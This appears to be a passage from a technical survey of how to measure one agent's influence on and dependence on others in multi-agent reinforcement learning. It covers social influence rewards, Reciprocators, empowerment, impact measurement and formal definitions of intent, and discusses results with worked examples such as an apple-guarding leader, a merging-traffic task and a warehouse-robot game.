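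The paper tests each term separately in a task where four agents influence one another through messages. Each agent has its own production line and can consume an item for 1 point, explore, or do nothing. Exploring brings no immediate reward, but enough successful attempts raise production for everyone. An attempt is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at once. The rewards in the β and γ terms include a curiosity bonus, so agents also gain by leading others to unfamiliar states.

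All three versions earned more than agents with curiosity alone. The β term produced the highest total return and the most consistent results, while the α term produced the most exploration. In the β teams, two agents did most of the exploring and the other two mostly consumed. This may be an efficient division of labour, or two agents may be living off the work of the others, and the total return doesn't distinguish these cases. The results come from three training runs on one task, in which no action directly harms another agent, so they are evidence that the β term helps team performance, but not that it protects against threats.

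### Rewarding an agent for good responses

*CARGO* also multiplies influence by a value, but it uses the value of the other agent's response to the whole team. The method trains automated vehicles to merge onto a main road among human drivers. Vehicle k's contribution reward is the sum, over the other vehicles j, of

wₖⱼ · log [ p(aⱼ|aₖ) / average of p(aⱼ|a) over k's possible actions ] · [ Q(aⱼ) − average Q under j's policy ]

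Here aⱼ is vehicle j's next action, Q is the team's expected return, and wₖⱼ reduces or removes the reward when the evidence of influence is weak. The logarithm is positive if vehicle k made the action more likely and negative if it made it less likely. The last factor is positive if the action was better for the team than vehicle j's usual behaviour and negative if it was worse. Vehicle k therefore earns a reward for encouraging good actions and for discouraging bad ones.

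The table shows the results in medium traffic. Success means that every vehicle on the ramp merges without a collision. Some attempts end in neither success nor a crash.

| Reward added to the task reward | Success | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 9.7% |
| Influence alone | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Team value alone | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| Influence multiplied by team value | 50.7% | 2.7% |

Rewarding influence alone did worse than adding no reward, but with three training runs per method, this difference could be due to chance. Combining influence and value had a clearer benefit. In heavy traffic, removing the combined reward reduced the success rate from 31.0% to 2.3%.

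But this formula doesn't rule out threats either. In the apple example, suppose the team's return is the follower's reward and w is 1. The follower becomes more likely to go for the apple when the leader stands aside, and more likely to stay away when the leader guards it. Each response is the follower's better option in that situation, and the contribution reward averages 0.285 in both cases. The leader gets credit when the follower responds well to its situation, but the credit doesn't depend on whether the leader made that situation better or worse.

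The task reward and a separate measure, causal responsibility, have to make up for this. The responsibility measure compares the risk to each vehicle after vehicle k's actual action with the risk under a safer version of vehicle k's policy. Risk is the average predicted cost of the worst two of eight simulated futures. Only increases in risk count, so a vehicle can't offset endangering one neighbour by making another safer. Training then requires larger corrections from vehicles with more responsibility. When all vehicles received equal responsibility, success in heavy traffic fell from 31.0% to 13.0%, and average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second.

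### Returning benefit and harm

These methods reward the influencer for helping, which assumes that a designer controls the influencer's reward. Zhou and colleagues instead train agents, called Reciprocators, that give other agents a selfish reason to help. They criticize the social influence reward because KL divergence doesn't show how a change in behaviour affects anyone's return. Their own measure, value influence, adapts the value of interaction from EDTI to single actions:

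VI(i→j) = Qⱼ(s,a) − average of Qⱼ over agent i's usual actions

Qⱼ is agent j's expected return. The average holds the other agents' current actions fixed and weights agent i's actions by their probability under its policy. If the leader in the apple example stands aside 90% of the time, the follower gets an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8 points. The value influence is therefore +0.1 for standing aside and −0.9 for guarding.

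A Reciprocator keeps a running balance with each other agent i. At each step, it adds agent i's value influence on the Reciprocator and subtracts the Reciprocator's value influence on agent i:

B(t) = B(t−1) + VI(i→R) − VI(R→i)

The Reciprocator's intrinsic reward is the previous balance multiplied by its own current influence, B(t−1) · VI(R→i). Suppose the follower is now a Reciprocator, and the leader has just guarded the apple, leaving the follower with a balance of −0.9. If the follower then makes the leader 0.5 points worse off, it earns 0.45, whereas helping the leader by the same amount would earn it −0.45. If the leader does nothing further, retaliating also moves the balance to −0.4, because the Reciprocator's own influence is subtracted from it. This limits how long the Reciprocator is rewarded for retaliating.

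Zhou and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, averaging −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner faced a Reciprocator, the learner got −1.06 and the Reciprocator got −1.03, so both came close to full cooperation.

The Reciprocator was also tested against MFOS, a method that learns to steer opponents by practising on many training runs in advance. MFOS exploited the ordinary learner, getting −0.65 while the learner got −1.88. Against the Reciprocator it had only a small advantage, getting −0.98 while the Reciprocator got −1.06.

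In another game, Coins, each of two agents has its own colour of coin. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Two Reciprocators learned to collect mainly their own coins and earned about 8 points each per 32 steps. An ordinary learner also left more of the other agent's coins alone when it trained with a Reciprocator, and both earned positive rewards.

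In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with sampled play, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the other agent cooperates predictably, its actions no longer differ from its average, so its value influence falls to zero. The Reciprocator then has little to reciprocate and starts to exploit the other agent, until the other agent's defections restore the intrinsic reward.

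Reciprocators also need to observe the full state and everyone's actions and rewards, a requirement the original influence reward was meant to avoid. Their intrinsic reward sometimes favors harming another agent in retaliation. This encourages cooperation if the other agent is still learning, because it can avoid retaliation by changing its behaviour. An agent with a frozen policy can't learn from being punished.

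### Giving agents more control, or taking it away

Another approach looks at what agents are able to do instead of how much reward they get. Empowerment is the most information an agent's actions can carry about its future state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′;A | S = s)

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight positions has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that cannot move has zero. Empowerment doesn't depend on which actions the agent usually takes, because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions.

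The same idea can measure one agent's potential influence on another. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for being responsive to its teammates. They measure responsiveness as the most information that a teammate's action could carry about the agent's next action. A team can then settle on a predictable routine and still earn the reward, provided its members would react if a teammate did something else. The social influence reward would fall to zero in such a routine.

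Van der Heiden and colleagues tested their rewards in tasks where all agents share one reward. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. They succeeded in 61.9% of episodes with the social influence reward, compared with 80.5% for the same kind of training without it. Rewarding responsiveness instead raised the rate to 89.9%, and a related reward for the whole team's control over its future state raised it to 95.9%. But an agent that responds reliably to others also responds reliably to threats. Empowerment doesn't measure whether a reaction is good, as the researchers note, so they rely on the task reward to select useful ones.

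Game designers have used empowerment to produce both helpers and enemies. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically motivated general companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion that supports the player. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned this into an adversary that reduces the player's empowerment. By default, it chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of

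0.5 · E(own) − 0.5 · E(player) + 0.1 · E(adversary→player)

The last term is the adversary's potential influence on what the player perceives, which keeps the adversary close enough to interfere. Only the player's empowerment has a negative sign.

When the adversary could only move, it approached the player and blocked its way. Once it could also push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked every path back. Guckelsberger and colleagues then let the adversary heal the player as well. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player when it was about to die. The player stayed too weak to escape, and the adversary kept its control over the player. A reward based on immediate benefit would count this healing as help, because it increases the player's health and keeps it alive. When the adversary's own empowerment was given less weight, it let the player die.

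These are individual demonstrations in a small game, where the adversary calculates its moves assuming the player acts at random. They show the variety of behaviour the formula can produce, but not how well it works against skilled players.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* distinguishes agents by whose empowerment they try to increase. An egoistic agent picks the action that most increases its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent picks the one that most increases the empowerment of a chosen other agent. The first test uses two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each controlled by an agent that tries to influence that pendulum's angle.

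When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually held itself upright and restricted the weaker one. When they were about equally strong, both could reach the upright position, though each generally had less control than an agent that dominated its partner. When one agent was altruistic, the other could stand upright even when it was too weak to do so alone.

A simulated flock of 125 egoistic agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions, instead of tending to fly in one direction as usual. In a flock of 100 where the rest served a single leader, the followers aligned with one another while the leader moved against them. The leader gained control over its own direction, but the followers gave up much of their control over theirs.

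Giving an agent more control doesn't always help it. If the follower's apple is at the end of a narrow passage, a helper that maximizes the follower's options may keep the follower in the open, away from the apple. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect their approach to suit games in which progress brings more options, which is common in games but not guaranteed elsewhere.

### Better off than what?

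To distinguish help from harm, a measure needs the direction of the effect on the other agent's return and a baseline to compare that return with. Value influence uses the influencer's own usual behaviour as the baseline, so an agent that usually threatens others can look generous when it refrains. If the leader guards the apple nine times out of ten, the follower usually gets 0 points. Standing aside then has a value influence of +0.9, compared with +0.1 for a leader that usually stands aside and 0 for one that always does.

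This doesn't matter if the leader is simply rewarded for the follower's gains, because standing aside is 1 point better than guarding, whatever the average is. But it matters when a Reciprocator uses the measure to decide what it owes. Zhou and colleagues update the average slowly, using records of earlier episodes, so that another agent can't shift it quickly. Even so, a leader that has made threats for long enough will get credit for withdrawing them.

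A fixed baseline, such as what the follower would get if the leader were absent, avoids this. If the follower behaves the same when the leader is absent as when the leader stands aside, standing aside counts as 0 and guarding as −1, however often the leader does either. The designer has to choose the baseline, and the leader's absence may not be a natural choice in games where agents constantly depend on one another.

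Cooperation also has to benefit more than one agent. The altruistic flock helps its leader but harms everyone else, and a leader could help one follower by harming another. A measure of the team's advantage, like the gate in MAGIC, accounts for this only when all the agents share a reward. When they don't, an influence measure can represent cooperation only if the designer adds the effect on each agent's return, including the influencer's, compared with a fixed alternative. In a social dilemma, mutual defection is an obvious alternative. By this standard, the Reciprocator and the ordinary learner cooperated, since each got about −1 per round instead of −2.

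## What do influence measures say about how much one agent depends on another?

Value influence is zero for a leader that always stands aside, even though it could start guarding the apple at any time and make the follower lose a point. To measure how much the follower depends on the leader, we have to consider everything the leader could do and how much of it would change the follower's return.

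### Dependence as a yes-or-no question

Agent j is independent of agent i if no action of agent i ever changes agent j's expected return. In symbols, for every state s, every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and every pair of actions aᵢ and âᵢ,

Qⱼ(s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ) = Qⱼ(s, a₋ᵢ, âᵢ)

Qⱼ is agent j's expected return if the agents take these actions now and follow their usual policies afterwards. It includes both direct effects on agent j's reward and later effects through the state.

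This criterion comes from research on teams that have to choose a joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, too many to compare one by one at every step. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, split the team's value into parts that each involve only a few agents, and draw a coordination graph with an edge between any two agents that must coordinate directly. In their example, four agents have the total value

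Q₁(a₁,a₂) + Q₂(a₂,a₄) + Q₃(a₁,a₃) + Q₄(a₃,a₄)

Agent 4 appears only in Q₂ and Q₄, so it can work out its best reply to each combination of a₂ and a₃ without considering agent 1. The other agents then treat the value of that reply as a new function of a₂ and a₃, and the next agent works out its best reply in the same way.

The edges in a coordination graph can change with the agents' situation. *Context Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs*, by Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, describes two agents that lose 1,000 points if they meet in a narrow hallway and both move forward. They need to coordinate in the hallway but not when they are far apart. In practice, designers usually fix the graph before training, as *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) notes.

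One agent can depend on another even when a coordination graph has no edge between them. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a coordination graph by writing the team's value as a sum of terms for single agents and for connected pairs. An edge in this kind of graph means that two agents' choices have to fit together. If a follower gets a reward of 1 whenever the leader goes right, whatever the follower does, a term for the leader alone is enough. The graph then needs no edge between them, although the leader decides the follower's whole return.

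*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) keeps the yes-or-no approach but uses separate graphs for rewards and states. One graph shows which agents' states and actions affect a given agent's immediate reward, and the other shows which ones affect its next state. A leader that can only move a messenger may therefore still affect the follower's reward a few steps later, through the messenger.

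Agents are rarely strictly independent, which is a drawback for any yes-or-no account of dependence. Such an account treats an effect of 0.001 points the same as an effect of 100, and a graph that includes every effect, however small, may connect every agent to every other.

### How much one action could change

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define influence measurement functions that assign each ordered pair of agents a number instead of a yes or no. The number must be positive if some action of agent i can change agent j's expected return, and zero otherwise. They don't otherwise specify the scale, because they think the right quantity depends on its use.

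Their own measure starts from the impact sample:

U(i→j) = max Qⱼ(s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ) − min Qⱼ(s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

The maximum and minimum range over agent i's actions, with the state and the other agents' actions held fixed. In the apple example, the leader's impact is 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1, regardless of how often it guards the apple. Impact is never negative, so it measures how much the leader can change the follower's return, but not whether the leader uses that power to help.

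Holding the other agents' actions fixed also reveals joint effects. If someone earns a point whenever the alarm sounds, the two agents who control it each have an impact of 1 on that person, even though each agent's average causal effect was zero.

Total impact measurement (TIM) averages the impact samples over the states and joint actions that occur under the current policies. State impact measurement (SIM) averages them only over the joint actions in one state. The two can differ greatly. If the follower spends one step in a thousand on a bridge where the leader can lower its score by 50 points, and the leader has no effect on it elsewhere, the SIM on the bridge is 50 but the TIM is 0.05.

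Pieroth and colleagues use long-run average rewards instead of discounted ones, so their Qⱼ subtracts agent j's average reward from each reward after an action and sums the results. They arrange the TIM values in a table with a row for each influencer and a column for each influenced agent. An agent's column shows which agents it most needs to coordinate with, and its row shows whose returns it should consider when it acts.

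### When influence on actions and impact disagree

In the original matching game, the follower copies a coin-tossing leader nine times out of ten. The leader has an influence of 0.531 bits on the follower's action, but its impact is zero because the follower's expected return is the same whichever action the leader takes. The follower is therefore independent of the leader by the criterion above.

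Conversely, the follower may always go left while the leader's move alone decides the follower's reward. The leader's influence on the follower's action is then zero, but its impact is 1, the full range of the follower's reward.

Influence on actions can therefore be positive when agents are independent and zero when one depends completely on another, so it is not an influence measurement function in the sense of Pieroth and colleagues. It can still be useful for encouraging signalling, but it is a poor guide to which agents rely on which others.

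Impact has limitations too. It depends on which actions the leader has. If the leader in the matching game can also hide its choice, so the follower has to guess, its impact rises from 0 to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Impact also doesn't measure changes in risk. A leader that can replace a guaranteed point with a coin toss between 0 and 2 points has no impact, because the expected return is the same.

Finally, impact measures the effect of only one action at a time. Suppose the leader can lock the follower out permanently by pressing a button ten times in a row, but normally presses it in only 1% of steps. After a single press, the calculation has the leader return to its usual policy, under which it will almost never make the other nine presses. The TIM is therefore close to zero, even though the leader could choose to lock the follower out at any time.

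### What the leader does and what it could do

Mutual information measures actual influence, so it reflects the leader's habits. Channel capacity measures potential influence, the most information the leader's action could carry:

C = max over p(aᵢ) of I(Aᵢ;Aⱼ)

Channel capacity is the maximum mutual information between a leader's actions and a follower's, taken over all possible probabilities for the leader's actions while the follower's response to each action stays fixed. Empowerment is a channel capacity, and *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to the future actions of other agents.

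The table compares the measures in the games above. The first two columns of numbers are in bits, and impact is in points.

| Game and leader | Mutual information of actions | Capacity | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game, leader tosses a coin | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Matching game, leader always goes right | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Apple game, leader guards half the time | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Apple game, leader always stands aside | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
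| Leader alone decides the follower's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth row shows that a strong dependence can go undetected when the leader rarely or never varies its action. The follower has never seen the apple guarded, so a record of their play shows no influence, but capacity and impact are as high as for a leader that guards the apple half the time.

A simpler way to remove the effect of the leader's habits is to give all its actions the same probability, as Seitzer and colleagues do. But the result depends on how many similar actions the leader has. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit because the actions have two distinct effects and the agent could produce each one half the time.

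*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and actual control with a hiker. At the top of a mountain, the hiker has potential control because many trails are available, even while staying put. The hiker exercises actual control by walking down one of them.

They also prove that, when states vary continuously, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still gain almost nothing from it when it receives a new reward function. Between agents, too, a larger capacity in bits need not mean a larger impact in points. A leader that can send the follower to any of eight equally good rooms has a capacity of 3 bits over the follower's position but no impact, while a leader that chooses between a room worth 0 points and a room worth 100 has a capacity of 1 bit and an impact of 100.

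Capacity measures how much an agent could influence another by varying its own behavior, given how the other agent currently responds. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates how much control a person has while treating a robot's policy as part of the environment, so the result can change with the robot's policy. Similarly, a leader's capacity falls to zero if the follower stops copying it.

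That paper also lets the person react to events as they happen, whereas in the original definition of empowerment, the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two levers opens the left gate, a leader that commits before the toss has no control over which gate opens, while one that sees the toss first has 1 bit of control.

If two agents respond to the same lamp, their actions can be correlated even when neither influences the other. Channel capacity calculated from observed probabilities counts this correlation as influence, as mutual information does. *Empowerment* (2013) therefore interprets capacity causally, which requires the probabilities that result from setting the leader's action.

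### Learning impact from experience

To calculate an impact, we need the returns that would follow from actions the agent didn't take. Pieroth and colleagues estimate them by learning Qⱼ from play, then update a running average after every step:

ν(new) = (1 − α) ν(old) + α U(i→j)

The step size α shrinks over time. The running average provably converges if every agent gives every action a nonzero probability in every state, the agents keep returning to all states, and the estimate of Qⱼ converges. The limit is the TIM calculated from the final estimate of Qⱼ, and this may differ from the true TIM.

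A second result shows that this difference is at most twice the largest error in the estimate of Qⱼ. It can be twice the error because the highest return can be overestimated, and the lowest underestimated, by that amount. If both of the leader's actions are worth 5 points to the follower, estimates of 5.1 and 4.9 give an impact of 0.2 instead of zero.

As with the earlier measures, such errors don't cancel out, and their effect grows with the number of actions. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, an agent with no influence appears, on average, to have an impact of 1.13 points with two actions and 2.33 with five.

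Rare actions again cause the most trouble, because impact gives them full weight but there are few examples to learn from. If the leader never takes an action, there are no examples of it, and the convergence proof doesn't apply. How often the leader takes each action therefore still affects how well impact can be estimated, even though it isn't part of the definition.

Pieroth and colleagues tested the method in small random games with five agents, five states and two actions per agent, where they could calculate the true values. They chose in advance which agents depended on which, and ran each test 50 times. The error fell steadily in every setting. The final error was highest with the fewest dependencies, because noise in the estimates made independent agents look dependent. The error also fell when the agents were still learning, though more slowly. This fits another of their proofs,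 which shows that small changes in the policies can't abruptly change TIM or SIM.

The next experiment used a three-player version of Coins on a 10 × 10 grid. Agent 2 loses 2 points when agent 1 takes one of its coins, agent 3 loses 2 points when either of the others takes one of its coins, and agent 1 never loses points. The agents learned to grab every coin they could. Averaged over ten runs, agent 1 had a high estimated impact on everyone, agent 2 had a high estimated impact on itself and agent 3, and agent 3's estimated impact was mostly on itself.

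This order matches the penalties, which the method had to infer from play. The estimates could not be checked against true values, so the test is stronger evidence for their order than for their sizes. As expected, SIM's estimate of agent 1's impact on agent 2 was much higher when agent 1 stood beside agent 2's coin than when it stood beside its own. But these estimates varied more between runs, and Pieroth and colleagues compare them only with each other.

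In *On the Detection of Mutual Influences*, Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019) want to detect dependence between devices that may belong to different owners, such as security cameras with overlapping views. Each device looks for a statistical link between its own reward and another device's settings. The method requires each agent to see the full state and everyone's actions.

One example is a saw that moves only if one robot pushes while the other pulls. If both robots choose at random, then, as with the alarm, knowing one robot's choice doesn't help predict whether the saw will move unless the other's choice is also known.

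*MA-WAM* (2026) changes one agent's action inside a learned model and measures how much the predicted next observation of every other agent changes. The resulting graph correlated with the paths along which the model passes information between agents, at 0.964 and 0.926 in two tasks. However, the graph measures changes in what agents will see, so it includes changes that don't affect their returns.

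### What an agent needs to know about the others

Even an accurate impact value doesn't help an agent decide how to respond. For that, it needs to predict how the others will affect its situation, though it may not need to know much else about them. A waiter, for instance, needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, make this precise with influence-based abstraction, which works as follows:

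1. Choose the agent's local variables, which must include everything that directly affects its observations and rewards.
2. Find every link from outside into these variables. The variable or action at the outer end of a link is an influence source, u.
3. Find the part of the agent's local history, D, that helps to predict the sources. Given D, the rest of its history must add nothing.
4. Calculate the probabilities of the sources given D, written I(u|D), for every time step.

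The full list of these probabilities is the influence point. The agent uses it to predict its next local state x′ from its current local state x and its action a:

p(x′|x,D,a) = Σ p(x′|x,a,u) I(u|D)

In one example, a satellite can plan a route for a Mars rover, but doing so uses up its battery. Suppose the battery is charged half the time. A charged satellite sends a plan with probability 0.5 at each step until it succeeds, and one with a flat battery never does. The rover should expect a plan at the first step with probability 0.25. If none arrives, the probability falls to 0.17 at the second step and 0.10 at the third, because each step without a plan makes a flat battery more likely. The rover only has to remember how long it has waited, so it can leave the battery out of its model.

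Sometimes an agent has to remember more. When two robots search a house for the same object, each can infer something about where the other has looked from the fact that neither has found it yet. To predict the other's location, each robot may need to remember the history of its own location and the object's, and whether either robot has found the object.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an agent can find an exact best response to the other agents' policies using only its local variables and the influence point. Two sets of policies that produce the same influence point are therefore equivalent for that agent. However, calculating the influence point can be very hard, although some kinds of problem have enough structure to make it manageable.

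A simple influence point doesn't imply weak dependence. If the satellite always sends a plan at the first step, the rover has almost nothing to predict, yet it may perform poorly without the plan. We can measure dependence by calculating the influence points for two different satellite policies and comparing the rover's best possible return under each.

This comparison lets the agent adapt, whereas impact holds its policy fixed. Suppose a follower has to match the leader's choice without seeing it. If the leader always goes right, the follower learns to do the same and gets 1 point per round. If the leader then goes left once, the follower loses that point, so the leader's impact is 1. But if the leader switches to the left permanently, the follower can switch too and loses nothing in the long run. If the leader starts tossing a coin, the follower can get at most 0.5 points per round on average,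 even after adapting.

### Dependence on unfamiliar partners

An agent that trains only with copies of itself may do badly with new partners. Training with a more varied group helps, but it costs more and isn't equally useful everywhere. A self-driving car has to adjust to other drivers far more at a roundabout than on a highway. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, propose the Level of Influence to predict where varied partners are worth the cost:

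I(R; Θ | Φ)

R is the agent's total reward in a game, Θ is its partner's policy and Φ is its own. The Level of Influence measures how much information the choice of partner gives about the agent's reward. It varies the partner's whole policy, so it can capture effects that take many actions to produce, like the ten presses of the button.

The Level of Influence also captures changes in risk. If half of all partners always give the agent 1 point and the other half give it 0 or 2 points on a coin toss, the Level of Influence is 1 bit, although the expected reward is the same. But the measure ignores how large a difference is, so partners that reliably change the reward from 10 to 11 count as much as partners that change it from 0 to 100.

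Chen and colleagues tested the measure in four two-player games, each on a small, a medium and a large map. They trained some agents with copies of themselves and others in groups of three or five, then measured how much group training improved rewards with unfamiliar partners. The correlations below follow from their results.

| Game | Level of Influence (small, medium, large) | Average gain from varied partners | Correlation |
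|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1.29, 1.36, 1.44 | 1.4, 3.8, 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Pure coordination | 1.12, 1.07, 0.98 | 1.8, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.38, 1.39, 1.18 | 7.1, 9.5, 3.8 | 0.92 |
| Stag hunt | 1.40, 1.43, 1.42 | 5.2, 8.1, 5.2 | 0.67 |

The correlations average 0.85 across the four games, but each is calculated from only three maps. Two unrelated sets of three numbers would have a correlation of 0.98 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The four games together are better evidence, because chance alone would produce an average of 0.85 or more only about once in 200 tries. But in the stag hunt, the three levels differ by less than their standard deviations.

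The measure doesn't work as well for comparing different games. Chicken on the small map has a higher Level of Influence than the prisoner's dilemma on the large map, but a much smaller gain. The levels may also be too high, because Chen and colleagues estimated each pair's distribution of rewards from only six games. With so few games, chance alone can make two partners seem to produce different rewards.

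In a longer version of the paper, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used the measure to divide a fixed training budget between maps. Agents trained this way earned more on average than agents trained with an equal budget for each map.

Varied partners may be valuable even when the Level of Influence is zero, although Chen and colleagues argue that they have little value in that case. In the stag hunt, a player that hunts hare gets 2 points whatever its partner does, while a player that hunts stag gets 4 if its partner joins in and 0 otherwise. An agent that has learned to always hunt hare therefore has a Level of Influence of zero, and its partner has no impact on it. Training with partners that reliably hunt stag could still double its reward. Once it hunts stag, however, its partner's impact on it is 4 points.

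## Does a strong influence show that the agent intended it?

In the stag hunt, a partner that stays away can leave a stag hunter 4 points worse off. Its impact is the same whether it wanted to spite the hunter, wanted to catch a hare or got lost. Measures of influence on actions also don't distinguish intended effects from accidental ones. Suppose the leader slips on wet ground and lands in front of the follower's apple. The follower turns back with probability 0.9, just as it does when the leader stands guard. If we record the fall as the leader's action, the leader has the same capacity and impact as one that guards the apple on purpose.

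In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intending an action separately from intending an outcome. By their definition, an agent intends an action if it could have done something else and no alternative had a higher expected utility. A leader that slips has no alternative at that moment, so it does not intend to block the path. They likewise conclude that a climber imagined by the philosopher Donald Davidson does not intend to let go of his companion's rope. The climber could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he does so by accident.

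An agent can also act deliberately without intending all the consequences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob knew the car would burn, but he didn't start the fire to destroy it.

### Would the agent still do it if the outcome were certain anyway?

Under the formal definitions, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob starts a fire to collect insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

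To apply the test to agents that respond to one another, we need a model of both their choices and the effects of interventions. Hammond and colleagues provide one, the causal game, which is a graph with three kinds of variables: chance events, agents' decisions and their utilities, or payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and every other arrow shows a direct effect. Once the agents have chosen their policies, the graph is an ordinary causal model in which we can set any variable from outside.

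A causal game also distinguishes interventions that agents know about when they choose their policies from those they don't. In one example, a firm can't see whether a worker is hard-working, so it may treat a degree as a sign of hard work. It still does so if someone secretly forces a worker to go to university. But if the firm knows that a lottery decides who goes, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work, and the firm's best policy is to hire everyone. The test of intent requires an intervention the agent knows about, because it depends on what the agent would choose if the outcome were guaranteed.

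Another example has two robots in a warehouse. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. Moving quickly earns more but breaks something a third of the time. Robot two sees how robot one moves and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages but costs it 1 point, and half the time it gets in robot one's way and leaves robot one with nothing. Robot two gets 6 points if everything ends up in good repair. The expected payoffs are:

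| Robot one | Robot two | Payoff to robot one | Payoff to robot two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves quickly | Stays put | 4 | 4 |
| Moves quickly | Patrols | 2 | 5 |
| Moves slowly | Stays put | 2 | 6 |
| Moves slowly | Patrols | 1 | 5 |

When robot one moves quickly, robot two does best by patrolling, which halves robot one's payoff. To test whether robot two intends this obstruction, suppose something else were certain to obstruct robot one just as often. Robot two would still get 5 points for patrolling and 4 for staying put, so it would still patrol, which means it does not intend the obstruction. If someone else were certain to repair any breakage, robot two would get 6 points for staying put and 5 for patrolling. It would then stay put, which means it does intend the repairs when it patrols.

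Hammond and colleagues also conclude that robot two does not intend the obstruction. But in their version the robot intends to affect only its own payoff, because their graph has no separate variable for repairs. The test can only detect intentions about variables the modeller has included.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write the test for an action a as an inequality:

E[U | a] ≤ max E[U | a′, with O as it would be under a]

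U is the agent's utility, O is a set of variables, and the maximum is over the alternative actions a′. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if the inequality holds for O but fails for every smaller subset of O. The second condition excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

The set O can contain more than one variable because an agent can have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both deaths were certain, so he intends both.

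An agent can deserve blame for an effect it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the blame for an action, compared with an alternative, as

(increase in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where a larger N gives less weight to the agent's costs. Patrolling raises the probability of obstruction by 0.5, and staying put would cost robot two 1 point. With N set to 10, its blame for the obstruction is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Some legal definitions go further and count almost certain side effects as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, at least as a means to something else.

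### Why an agent can't intend what it can't influence

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value the variable takes. A surgeon operates to affect whether a patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended outcome must be the best of the possible outcomes for the agent.

Ward and colleagues show that this addition can give the wrong answer. In their example, a recommendation algorithm gains utility when a user watches what it shows, and it can get the user to watch by showing something addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more utility, but the algorithm can't cause this. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends only the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, since that is its best outcome.

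Their own definition looks at outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes all the chance factors. An agent with policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes in certain settings if, for some alternative policy π̂,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with those outcomes as under π in those settings]

and the inequality fails for any smaller set of outcomes or settings. When the user is asleep, the outcome is the same under every policy. Guaranteeing it makes no difference, so the definition leaves those settings out. The algorithm intentionally causes only the viewing that its choices affect.

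Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause something that it believes would happen whatever it did. For the agent to intend an outcome, the graph must contain a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. Influence measures provide evidence about the first path, but the agent's reason for acting lies on the second.

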